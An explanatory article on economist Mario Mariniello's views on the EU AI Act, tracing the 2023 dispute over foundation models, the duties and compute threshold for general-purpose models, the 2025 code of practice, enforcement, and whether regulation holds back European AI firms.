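# Mario Mariniello on regulating general-purpose AI and foundation models in the EU AI Act

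## Mariniello and the 2023 dispute over foundation models

Mario Mariniello is an economist at Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, who writes on artificial intelligence, digital markets and competition policy. Much of his recent work concerns the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Among other things, the Act places duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. These models can perform many different tasks, and other firms can build them into many products. In 2023 most people called them foundation models, and whether the law should bind their makers at all became the main disagreement between national governments and the European Parliament in the last weeks of the negotiation. That dispute shaped the finished Act, which Mariniello wrote about in 2025 and 2026.

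### An economist of digital markets

Mariniello specialises in industrial organisation, the study of how firms compete and why a few firms dominate some markets. He received his doctorate in the field from the European University Institute in Florence in 2008. From 2007 to 2012 he worked on antitrust and merger cases in technology and transport as a member of the Chief Economist Team at DG Competition, the European Commission's antitrust department. He joined Bruegel in October 2012, according to the World Economic Forum's *Mario Mariniello*. He later went back to the Commission as Digital Adviser at the European Political Strategy Centre, its in-house think tank under President Jean-Claude Juncker, then returned to Bruegel to lead a project on the future of work. Oxford University Press published his book *Digital Economic Policy* in 2022.

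Mariniello's early writing on AI was about the workplace. Hoffmann and Mariniello (2021), in *Biometric technologies at work*, classified AI tools that draw inferences from workers' bodies and behaviour according to what employers use them for. They wanted the law to require companies that use AI, especially larger ones, to assess its effect on work processes together with their staff. In a post on platform work, *An inclusive European Union must boost gig workers’ rights*, Mariniello (2021) noted that planned protections against algorithmic surveillance overlapped with the draft AI Act, and that legislators would have to make the two fit. So he was thinking about AI regulation well before ChatGPT, and he approached it by use, as the Commission's draft did. We can infer little from this about his view of models that have no particular use.

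By 2023 he had most likely left Bruegel for the Commission. BRINK's *How Well Is the EU Regulating the Digital Space?*, an undated interview that mentions his 2022 book, introduces him as a member of the Commission's unit on the future of work. A copy of Bruegel's *Mario Mariniello* page stored in May 2024 describes his fellowship in the past tense. The current biography, also titled *Mario Mariniello*, and the College of Europe's *Mario Mariniello* both say he worked on AI in workplaces at DG Employment, the Commission's employment department, but neither gives years. If he had moved by 2023, he was an official of one of the institutions negotiating the Act, though his department was not closely involved in the negotiation. Web searches, mostly in English, found no statement by him on foundation models from 2023.

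The BRINK interview is the closest Mariniello comes to stating a position on the 2023 dispute, though it is not very close. He gave his personal views there, with a disclaimer that the Commission's might differ. He rejected a laissez-faire approach to digital markets but also warned against reactions based more on emotion than on careful analysis of costs and benefits. Asked how policymakers can regulate AI when they may not fully understand it, he said they should start by using it themselves, because regulators who do not know a technology will probably get it wrong, a view that either side of the dispute could have endorsed.

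Mariniello's earliest dated views on the Act as a finished law are in Bruegel's *On tech regulation, the European Union should be bolder* (2025), published on 20 February. In it, he urged the Commission to enforce its digital laws firmly and to complement the AI Act where necessary, for example on AI in the workplace. Nine months later, in Bruegel's *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union’s digital deregulation push* (2025), he contrasted ex-ante rules, which a company must meet before it releases or uses a product, with ex-post rules, such as monitoring, court review and liability, which apply once the product is in use or has caused harm. This contrast recurs in his later work. He wrote that EU digital law leans towards ex-ante rules, to prevent possible irreversible harm, while American regulators tend to step in only after evidence of harm. He does not discuss general-purpose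 models in either text.

In 2026 Mariniello began writing regularly about the Act. Bruegel lists a 24 March article against deregulating AI and an 11 June policy brief whose summary proposes a lighter ex-ante burden in exchange for robust ex-post monitoring, judicial review and liability. On 16 September he called for more supervision and liability to deal with harm after deployment, and on 9 November for an international compact on reporting AI incidents. It would be a mistake to read the June proposal into his position in November 2023, when the question was whether makers of foundation models would face any binding rules. By 2026 binding rules existed, and an economist could ask whether they imposed burdens in the right place.

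### A law that sorts AI by use

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. According to Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the proposal regulated AI by level of risk. It prohibited certain uses whose risk the Commission considered unacceptable, set stringent rules for high-risk uses and required only transparency for certain low-risk ones. Kutterer adds that the Commission's impact assessment put high-risk applications at no more than 5 to 15 per cent of all applications, an estimate meant to answer criticism that the EU was overregulating a young market.

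The law assigns an AI system a level of risk based on its purpose, such as ranking job applicants, and that level determines what the company must do before it sells the system. A program that ranks applicants may share most of its code with one that filters spam, but the law treats them differently because a ranking mistake can keep someone from getting a job, which is more harmful than losing an email.

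A foundation model has no such purpose. Researchers at Stanford University coined the term in 2021 for any model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The same model may draft advertising copy for one customer and screen job applicants for another, and its developer may not know about either use. If the law treats the model as high-risk because somebody could use it for a high-risk purpose, then practically every such model is high-risk, and the Commission's figure of 5 to 15 per cent no longer holds. If the duties apply only once somebody builds a high-risk product from the model, they fall on the builder, who did not choose the training data and often cannot inspect it. Neither result is absurd, but the drafters of 2021 had not had to choose between them.

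Academic lawyers saw the difficulty within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023), in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, observed that AI regulation in the EU and elsewhere had focused on conventional models. *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023), an essay in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, went further and argued that the risk-based approach was too limited for large generative models. A version of the essay published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, describes how legislators first tried to extend the existing scheme to cover them. Parliament reportedly considered classifying AI-generated text as high-risk if a reader could mistake it for human writing. Legislators also added a definition of general-purpose AI to the draft and left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk rules would apply to it.

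Adding generated text to the list of high-risk uses would have kept the Act's form but somewhat weakened its logic, because text that passes for human writing is a type of output and can serve any purpose. Leaving the matter to the Commission postponed the decision. By the summer of 2023, Parliament had instead decided to regulate the model itself.

### Parliament's duties and the tiered compromise

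A law like the AI Act needs the agreement of the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which is made up of member states' governments. Once each has a position, the two negotiate with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues. The Council proposed its amendments to the AI Act in late 2022. Drake and Peets (2023), in *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*, report that Parliament's two lead committees agreed on their text on 11 May 2023, and that legislators hoped to finish before the end of the year because of the 2024 European elections. The full Parliament adopted the text by a large majority on 14 June. According to Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023), the text kept the conceptual approach of the Commission's proposal.

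Parliament added a layer to that approach. It defined a foundation model much as the Stanford researchers had, with the further condition that the model be "designed for generality of output". It also set ex-ante rules for the model as a component, giving its makers duties that applied whatever their customers did afterwards. Makers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, control the quality of their training data, and document the model well enough for downstream firms, which build products on it, to meet their own obligations.

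The case for regulating a component depends on its place in the production chain. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* compares foundation models with wholesale inputs in telecommunications. It reports that some commentators thought the law should apply only to products on the market, while others thought it should cover the whole production chain, including wholesale components. The comparison is apt up to a point, since retail telephone companies often depend on a network that one large firm owns, and regulators have long found that supervising the retailers does little about problems in the network.

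Even people who welcomed the duties Parliament proposed thought they applied too uniformly to developers. Bruegel's contribution that summer came from J. Scott Marcus, not Mariniello. In *Adapting the European Union AI Act to Deal with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2023) accepted that the 2021 draft might have suited the technology of its day but had not anticipated ChatGPT. Marcus argued that the new obligations would be positive steps, but that they lacked detail and would depend heavily on technical standards and guidelines still to come. Marcus thought it unnecessary to apply all of them in full to every developer, large or small, because doing so might impede innovation and entrench the leading firms, among which the paper named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

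This economic objection has a straightforward answer, which is to impose heavier duties on larger models. Negotiators took up that idea in the autumn. Jascha Bareis's opinion piece *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, describes a tiered approach that Parliament supported together with Spain, which then held the Council presidency. Makers of "high-impact" foundation models would have to carry out red-teaming before release, in which testers try to make the model misbehave or get round its safeguards. Outside auditors would examine the model and its data afterwards. Smaller models would be exempt from these heavier duties. The talks broke down over this proposal on 10 November 2023 because Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for foundation models.

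### The paper of 18 November

Eight days later the three governments circulated a joint paper with their alternative. Its premise was that the law covers "the application of AI and not the technology as such", according to a copy seen by Reuters, which Rinke quotes in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*. They believed the risks lay in how people use AI systems. They opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct".

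Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* describes how the proposal would work. Makers of foundation models would follow a code of conduct in line with principles that the G7 countries had agreed in their Hiroshima AI Process. They would publish technical data sheets, or model cards, describing the model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would take charge of AI governance and draw up guidelines. No sanctions would apply at first, and authorities could impose them only after repeated breaches of the code. The Act would cover general-purpose AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, and their uses, and would leave the underlying models to the code.

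This argument has merit because harm arises when a model is used and varies with the use. A rule for a specific application can therefore fit the danger far more closely than a rule for a model with many applications. The Commission had also built the Act on this principle, so the three governments could fairly say they were defending the original design against a late addition.

The model cards fit poorly with the premise that the risks lie only in applications. The governments wanted the model studied for bias because a firm that builds a hiring tool on somebody else's model inherits the model's biases and can learn of them only from the maker. In asking for this, they conceded that part of the risk comes from the technology itself. The two camps still disagreed about how far to trust the maker's own account of that risk, and what should happen if the account was false.

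Critics seized on the phrase "mandatory self-regulation". Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory without any enforcement or sanction, and described the plan as lofty principles that nobody from outside would check. The criticism about sanctions goes too far if Agence Europe's account is right, because the paper did provide for them after repeated breaches. The complaint about checking is stronger. Neither Agence Europe nor Reuters mentions an outside audit of what the companies would publish, and without some such check it is hard to see how anyone would establish a first breach, let alone the repeated breaches required for sanctions.

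Like the exchange that Mariniello proposed in June 2026, the paper called for lighter duties before release. Mariniello paired these with greater accountability afterwards, but according to the published accounts, the three governments offered no stronger liability or court review in return. They also put off the sanctions.

### The companies and the firms downstream

Bareis attributes the three governments' joint position to pressure from Aleph Alpha in Germany and Mistral in France, two of the few European firms building foundation models. The economic worry was that heavy obligations would put such firms out of business before they caught up with their American competitors. Bareis describes this pressure as part of a long campaign, and cites a 2021 estimate by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that technology companies spend more than €97 million a year on lobbying the EU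 institutions. The estimate covers the whole industry's lobbying on every subject, so it shows that the industry had the means to press its case, but not what persuaded the French, German and Italian governments.

Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, was concerned instead about models like its own, which anyone could download and modify. In *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*, it asked legislators to regulate the development of models cautiously, so as not to stifle independent researchers and hobbyists who share their work freely. It accepted robust oversight for models released commercially or deployed in sensitive systems. It also proposed that the Act cover only models above a certain level of capability and versatility, which is closer to the tiered compromise than to the three governments' paper.

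The critics' main reply concerned cost. Bareis argued that rules that apply only to applications shift the cost of compliance, along with the liability, from the largest AI companies to the thousands of small and medium-sized businesses and public agencies that adapt and use the models. A security gap or discriminatory bias in one model can spread into every application built on it, and each of those smaller organisations would then have to find the fault itself. Leicht (2023), in *The Economic Case for Foundation Model Regulation*, also thought the economic fears were misguided and expected strong rules for model makers to benefit the European economy. That claim depends on how many European firms build models and how many only use them.

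Bareis weakens his case somewhat by counting Aleph Alpha and Mistral among the "BigTech" companies, next to Meta and Alphabet. They were far smaller, and the governments worried that they would stay so. But the argument about cost applies to makers of any size. If one maker can find and repair a fault that a thousand customers would otherwise each have to look for, it is cheaper to give the duty to the maker. The argument fails only for faults that appear in a particular use and that no maker could have foreseen, and on those the three governments had a stronger case.

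In a policy brief of November 2025, Mariniello separates a regulation's efficiency effects, which increase the total value an economy produces, from its distributive effects, which determine who gets that value. He complains that governments like to present reforms as pure efficiency and keep quiet about distribution. He does not apply this distinction to foundation models, but it fits the 2023 dispute. The dispute raised a hard question of efficiency, whether upstream duties would slow European innovation, and a question of distribution, whether a start-up in Paris or a hospital in Naples should pay for testing a model. Calling the joint paper innovation-friendly did not answer the question of distribution.

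### From breakdown to agreement

Parliament kept its position through November. On 15 November, the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei, one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, said the negotiators could take foundation models out of the text and leave them to a future AI council and to later implementing acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts under a law. He added that this was not the outcome he wanted. Agence Europe judged that the joint paper of 18 November then made a tiered solution look less likely. Member states were due to meet on the subject on 21 November, and the negotiating teams of Parliament and Council had a technical session scheduled for 24 November.

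People outside the institutions also opposed the paper. On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that a weakened or failed AI Act "would be regarded as a historic failure". Bareis challenged the argument from international competition, which American technology figures framed as a race against China, by asking why the EU would want to compete with a state that uses AI to surveil and control its own society. He added that even the United States had given up its deregulatory stance with an executive order of 30 October, which required makers of foundation models to notify the federal government of their safety tests. The three governments could point out that, with elections due in 2024, Parliament had as much to lose from a failed negotiation as they did.

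The trilogue that opened on 6 December 2023 produced a political agreement on the whole Act. According to the International Bar Association, France and Germany had wanted a much lighter framework than the one Parliament and the Commission supported. They lost on the central point, because the agreement placed binding duties on the makers of general-purpose models, with heavier duties for the most capable models. It kept the idea of a code, but in a different role, as a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet those duties.

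## The rules for general-purpose models and the code of practice

The AI Act sets out the duties on model makers in a separate chapter. Article 1, in the marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists them separately from the requirements for high-risk systems. The think tank CERRE (2025) describes the result as a chain of three layers: the company that makes a model, the company that builds an AI system on it, and the organisation that uses the system. Parliament added the first of these layers.

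### Duties for all models

Article 53 applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The company must document how it trained and tested the model and give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. It must also give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations. The company must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rightsholders' opt-outs from data mining, and must publish a summary of the content it used for training.

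Article 53 obliges most makers only to describe the model, not to reduce its risks, which is much less than Parliament asked for in June 2023. A firm that builds a hiring tool on the model can now learn what kinds of data went into it and how the maker curated them. If those data are biased, the article gives the firm no right to have the bias corrected.

Makers of open-source models have even fewer duties. They are exempt from the two documentation duties if the licence lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model and they publish its weights, the numerical values that the model has learned. They must still have a copyright policy and a training summary, since weights reveal little about the training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. Suppliers of inputs to a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its maker on how they will share information.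 The Act exempts open-source suppliers from this rule, but CERRE notes that the exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The Act reserves its heavier duties for models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most capable models and can spread along the production chain. Under Article 51, a model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model based on criteria that include its size, its benchmark results and how many businesses and people use it. Because regulators cannot easily measure capabilities, especially before release, the Act presumes that a model belongs in the class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications).

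A common approximation lets anyone estimate the figure:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. With a training set of 15 trillion tokens, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. A model with 200 billion parameters needs 1.8 × 10^25, which is above it. With this training set, a model reaches the threshold at about 111 billion parameters.

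The Commission uses the same measure to decide which models count as general-purpose. Its guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative minimum of 10^23 operations for models that can generate text, speech, images or video. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches that minimum with only about 1.1 billion parameters, so the duties in Article 53 apply to some fairly small models.

Counting operations is useful mainly because a company knows roughly how many it will use before training begins. Article 52 can therefore require it to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Benchmarks are less dependable because a developer can tune a model to do well or badly on them. Training on this scale costs tens of millions of euros, so universities and most start-ups fall below the threshold without needing a separate exemption. A company can argue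 that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but the model remains classified as a systemic-risk model unless the Commission agrees.

CERRE reports concerns about whether training computation is a sufficient, or even a necessary, criterion for estimating risk. It also sees such thresholds as a significant shift away from technological neutrality, the principle that the law should not favour one technical method over another. The measure could miss a capable model because many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction counts in the formula. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion at a time needs about 2.9 × 10^24 operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. That is less than a third of the threshold, yet the model may outperform an older one well above the threshold. Letting a model reason for longer when answering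 a question also improves its results without adding to the training total. Conversely, an inefficient developer can exceed the threshold with a mediocre model.

The threshold also doesn't match the definition it serves. "Most advanced" is a relative standard, while 10^25 is a fixed number, close to what outsiders estimated for GPT-4 in 2023. As training runs grow, more and more models that are far from the frontier exceed it. The Commission can change the number through secondary legislation, and it can designate a dangerous model that falls below it. These powers make the threshold defensible as a first filter, but the Commission can designate a model below the threshold only if it notices the model, which nobody had to report.

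Article 55 adds four duties for makers of models in this class. They must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion. These rules are close to the tiered approach that Parliament and Spain supported in autumn 2023, except that they do not require an outside audit.

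### The code of July 2025

Article 55 leaves open which risks a company must look for and how much testing is enough. Article 56 provides for codes of practice to fill in such details. The European Policy Centre's *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (2025) explains that the code is meant to help companies comply while external bodies develop the technical standards.

The Commission received the final code on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, including model makers, smaller businesses, academics and rightsholders. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) judged that the code faced a challenging situation because EU policy had turned towards cutting red tape and closing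 the gap with competitors.

*From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) divides the code into baseline requirements for all makers and safety requirements for models with systemic risk. The baseline consists of two short chapters. The transparency chapter supplies a standard form for the documentation. The copyright chapter commits signatories, among other things, not to bypass paywalls when collecting data from the web and to obey the files websites use to exclude crawlers.

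The third chapter, on safety and security, is much longer. It names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The signatory must send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and what it has done about them. Independent evaluators must normally test the model too, unless it is similar to one already known to be safe or the signatory cannot find anyone qualified. The signatory must file an initial report of a serious incident within two days if it disrupts critical infrastructure and within 15 days if it seriously harms someone's health. The chapter therefore requires much of the outside checking that critics said was missing from the three governments' paper of November 2023.

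A company that signs the code can show that it meets its duties by following it, while one that does not sign has to show this by other adequate means and can probably expect more questions. Under Article 101, the Commission must also take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. Only formal European standards can create a legal presumption that a company complies, so signing the code does not. Even so, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi argued in Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* that the voluntary code will set the benchmark that companies have to meet.

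By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two European firms at the centre of the 2023 dispute, also signed. Elon Musk's company xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The European signatures are only weak evidence that the rules are a light burden, because both firms had to comply with the Act anyway and signing may have been the easier way to do so.

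In the French, German and Italian proposal, the code was the rule, and a company that broke it faced no sanction at first. Under the Act, a company does not have to follow the code, but it must still meet the Act's duties, and the Commission can fine it for a first breach. That answers Bareis's question about how self-regulation could be mandatory without enforcement, because the mandatory duties are now in the law.

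The safety chapter still contains some self-regulation. Each signatory sets its own level of acceptable risk and judges whether its model stays within it. Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, sees a tension between public oversight and the growing role of technology platforms as "co-stewards of regulation" in the combination of a binding Act and a voluntary code. Flores Moleón warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the body that should supervise it. The warning applies most strongly to these self-set limits, because a regulator with little experience of these models may find it hard to tell a company that its limit is too high.

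### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*, the Commission can request documents and information, evaluate models, and ask for measures that range from better compliance and risk mitigation to restricting or recalling a model. The AI Office exercises these powers on the Commission's behalf. Firms that build on a model can also lodge a complaint against its maker, which gives them some of the leverage they lacked in 2023.

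Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company for breaching its duties, withholding information or refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million, which could exceed a start-up's entire revenue, although the Commission has to keep each fine proportionate.

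The obligations apply from August 2027 to models that were already on the market in August 2025, according to Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Leading developers replace their models every few months, so this delay probably covers few of the models in wide use by late 2026.

The 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, mostly concerned other parts of the Act. Verfassungsblog (2026) lists its main changes. The deadline for standalone high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and the one for high-risk safety components in other products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Legislators also partly deferred the transparency rules for systems already on the market and banned AI systems designed to generate intimate images of people without their consent. None of these changes affects the obligations for general-purpose models, the compute threshold or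 the fines. The Commission's November 2025 proposal (Council of the EU copy) also aimed to centralise oversight of many AI systems built on general-purpose models, which would give the AI Office more products to supervise without adding to model makers' obligations.

Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports mounting questions about whether regulators have the resources to enforce the Act. The office's job is unusual because it has to check safety reports from companies that employ many of the people best qualified to assess them.

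### Mariniello on the model rules

Mariniello's most direct comments on these rules are in Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a policy brief of 5 March. The brief examines whether the Commission should hand an independent agency the enforcement of the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act, which governs competition on large platforms, and the Digital Services Act, which governs online content. Mariniello mentions the copyright and systemic-risk duties and the 3 per cent fine without judging whether they are the right ones. He objects that systemic risks are "not yet well-defined in practice" and that the Commission could exploit the vagueness for political ends, such as penalising foreign competitors.

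The code partly addresses this criticism by naming four risks. But it binds only its signatories and lets them decide what level of risk is acceptable, so the Commission still has considerable room for judgment.

Mariniello also writes that the Council and Parliament "rushed" the model provisions into the text after the release of ChatGPT. That description fits the duties Parliament proposed for foundation models better than the Council's work. The Council adopted a position covering general-purpose AI systems about a week after ChatGPT appeared, so it must have started drafting earlier. Mariniello is right on the broader point that the Commission had not anticipated the need for such provisions in its 2021 proposal.

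He uses this history to argue about who should enforce the rules. A simple game in the brief shows why the Commission may be a poor enforcer against American companies. The EU gains B from enforcing its rules, and the United States loses L. If the United States credibly commits to retaliating with a tariff, which would take D from the EU, and D is larger than B, then enforcement leaves the EU with B − D, which is negative. Doing nothing leaves it with zero, so it does nothing. If an independent agency enforces the rules instead, the EU can no longer choose to do nothing. Enforcement goes ahead whatever the United States threatens, and because a tariff would also hurt the United States, it has no reason to impose one.

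Mariniello recommends an agency only for the Digital Services Act, although the argument for one seems to suit the model rules well, since most of the largest model makers are American. He thinks AI and the law on it are changing too fast, and that moving enforcement out of the Commission would deprive it of expertise it needs while it is still rewriting the rules. He allows that an agency may become desirable once the framework settles, and notes that the AI Act requires the question to be reviewed in 2029. This is narrower than his position in Bruegel's *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025), which argued that the Commission cannot be both a political body and a credible watchdog, and counted the AI Act among the laws that had strengthened its role as enforcer.

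Kai Zenner, who runs the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, and the policy analyst Maria Koomen would centralise enforcement now. In their paper, which Euronews describes in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say* (2026), they count more than 171 digital laws and 315 regulatory bodies, and call for a single European agency to end the fragmentation. Fragmentation matters less for general-purpose models, because the AI Office already supervises them centrally. But an agency would add independence from the Commission, and Mariniello's own game supports Zenner and Koomen on that point more than his recommendation does.

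The brief is also somewhat inconsistent about discretion, which matters because EU case law limits the powers the Commission can delegate. It first gives the designation of general-purpose models as a leading example of the Commission's discretion, and says that judging whether a company has done enough about systemic risk may be subjective. Later it describes enforcement of the AI Act, including for general-purpose models, as largely checking conformity, with little discretion. The later description fits the documentation duties in Article 53, but Article 55 requires the kind of judgment that the brief earlier called complex.

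Mariniello notes that the Act does not require makers of general-purpose models to pay supervisory fees. Under the Digital Services Act, very large online platforms pay such fees, up to 0.05 per cent of their global annual net income. He argues that fee income makes an agency less vulnerable to political pressure through its budget. He does not propose a fee for model makers, though his reasoning would support one if enforcement moved out of the Commission.

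Mariniello does not discuss the compute threshold or the code in the main text of the March brief, or in his two shorter Bruegel pieces on the amendment, *The European Commission's Digital Omnibus could increase risks, not growth* (2025) and *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026). Bruegel's summary of his June 2026 brief covers EU AI regulation as a whole and mentions no specific rule for models.

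In his November 2025 brief for Bruegel, Mariniello wrote that regulation should stay close to the market failure it addresses, and he questioned the Act's accuracy requirement for high-risk systems because developers already compete on accuracy. This test suggests how he might assess the duties on models. The duty to reduce systemic risk looks easier to justify, since a model's buyers have little reason to pay for the safety of people who never use it. The case for the duty to inform downstream firms is less clear, because large customers can demand the information by contract, but a small firm that depends on one supplier often cannot.

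In an article of 24 March 2026, Mariniello wrote that rules tied to a system's intended purpose miss unexpected harmful uses, such as "nudification" algorithms, which produce fake nude images of real people. The duties in Article 55 partly fill this gap because they apply whatever the purpose. But they cover only the most capable models, and someone can build a nudification tool on a small image model trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. Legislators dealt with nudification by banning that use.

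## Whether binding rules hold back European AI companies

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to loosen the EU's rules on AI and data, partly to close the gap with the American technology sector. Mariniello rejected this reasoning in a Bruegel article of 24 March 2026. He saw "no convincing evidence" that Europe's protection of fundamental rights explains the weak performance of its AI markets, and thought it unclear what the economy would gain from weakening that protection. He was writing mainly about users' rights and the Act's rules for particular uses of AI, so his argument applies only indirectly to the duties of model makers.

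### A gap older than the laws

Europe's share of global spending on high-tech research and development fell from 22 per cent in 2003 to 18 per cent in 2013, while the American share fell from 55 to 53 per cent. Mariniello blames past industrial choices, above all Europe's preference for mid-tech sectors such as cars. He argues that the laws came too late to be the cause, because the EU's privacy law has applied only since 2018 and the AI Act was still not fully in force. *European Economic Growth in the Age of AI* (Meyers, 2025) likewise dates the decline of European productivity relative to the United States to the 2000s.

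The gap was already 33 percentage points in 2003 and had grown only to 35 points by 2013. These figures end five years before the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law Mariniello has in mind, so they cannot show whether later laws slowed a recovery. Europe also had privacy rules before 2018, including a 1995 data protection directive, and in November 2025 Mariniello himself cited a 2011 study among the evidence that privacy constraints can reduce profits. Regulation is still unlikely to be the main cause of a gap this large, but the dates alone do not rule out a smaller effect.

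Meyers offers a better test, which compares companies subject to the same European rules. Researchers found that when the United Kingdom was still in the EU, American-owned subsidiaries there used information technology better than local British firms. This suggests that the difference came from management, company culture and access to capital. However, the study dates from 2010, so it does not measure the AI Act's costs.

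Mariniello reports that from 2013 to 2024, private investment in AI came to $471 billion in the United States, $119 billion in China and about $50 billion in EU countries. He says access to finance can matter more than regulation. But regulation can itself put investors off. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, a paper from the American research organisation NBER, compares industries that depend heavily on data with others, in Europe and the United States, before and after the GDPR. In the data-dependent European industries, financing rounds that included American but no EU investors fell by 19.2 per cent relative to the comparison groups.

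Europe's rules may therefore explain some of its shortage of capital. If regulation had reduced all private AI investment in the EU by 19.2 per cent over the whole period, which is a generous assumption, the total without it would have been roughly $62 billion (50 ÷ 0.808), or 13 per cent of the American figure instead of 11 per cent. The extra $12 billion would matter a great deal to European start-ups, but it would barely narrow the gap with the United States.

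Energy is a weaker part of the argument. Mariniello reports that about half of EU businesses consider energy costs a significant negative, and that industrial electricity cost more than twice as much in the EU as in China in 2024. But his conclusion is about the gap with the United States, and he gives no US electricity price. Electricity also matters far more to a company that trains large models than to one that rents a model to sort job applications.

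Meyers describes two obstacles that affect both kinds of company. The first is that European firms outside the financial sector get 89 per cent of their financing from loans, compared with 25 per cent in the United States, and lenders avoid young companies with no earnings or collateral. The second is trade barriers inside the EU, which the International Monetary Fund estimates are equivalent to a tariff of 45 per cent on manufactured goods and 110 per cent on services. Some of these barriers come from differences between national rules, which a common European law can reduce.

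### The comparison with China

China is Mariniello's main example of a country that succeeds in AI under strict rules. He writes that Chinese companies may train chatbots only on government-approved information and face tight content moderation and limits on sending data abroad. The government keeps issuing new decrees, which creates uncertainty. Yet he cites an estimate that the best Chinese models are only two months behind the American ones.

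By December 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best public American ones, so the estimate of two months was about the right order of magnitude but now looks short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked highest among models that anyone can download on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Such comparisons leave out the stronger models that American companies have not released.

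A small gap is also weaker evidence about China's business environment than Mariniello suggests. In February 2026 he had written that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reportedly built its success on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A company that can learn from the leader's models may stay close behind even if conditions at home are poor. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026) reports disagreement about how much distillation matters. An American official said Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

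Chinese rules also differ in kind from European ones. Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act*, a 2024 analysis that is not by Mariniello, calls China's AI regulation "light-touch" and business-friendly. China's rules can be both strict and light-touch, because a government can closely control what chatbots tell the public and still ask little of a company that uses AI to screen borrowers. The AI Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to uses like screening borrowers. Chinese companies also benefit from what Meyers describes as vast public funding, which the EU cannot match. China's record therefore shows that a country can produce strong models under strict rules, but not how much the EU's rules hold back a European company without that support.

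### Protection has a price

Mariniello is more willing to discuss costs in his Bruegel policy brief of 20 November 2025. He models regulation as a way to produce two public goods. One is productivity, measured as the part of growth that more labour and capital do not explain. The other is "digital fairness", which includes privacy, safety and ethical standards for AI. He distinguishes efficiency from distribution by whether a reform raises the sum of the two goods, lowers one of them, or does both.

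Replacing a badly designed rule with a better one can increase both fairness and productivity. Once no such improvements remain, more fairness means less productivity. Mariniello cites surveys suggesting that Europeans care more about privacy, relative to growth, than Americans do. If the EU follows its citizens' preferences, its productivity will be lower than it would be under American preferences, even if every rule is perfectly designed. He concludes that in some areas the gap with the United States may never close.

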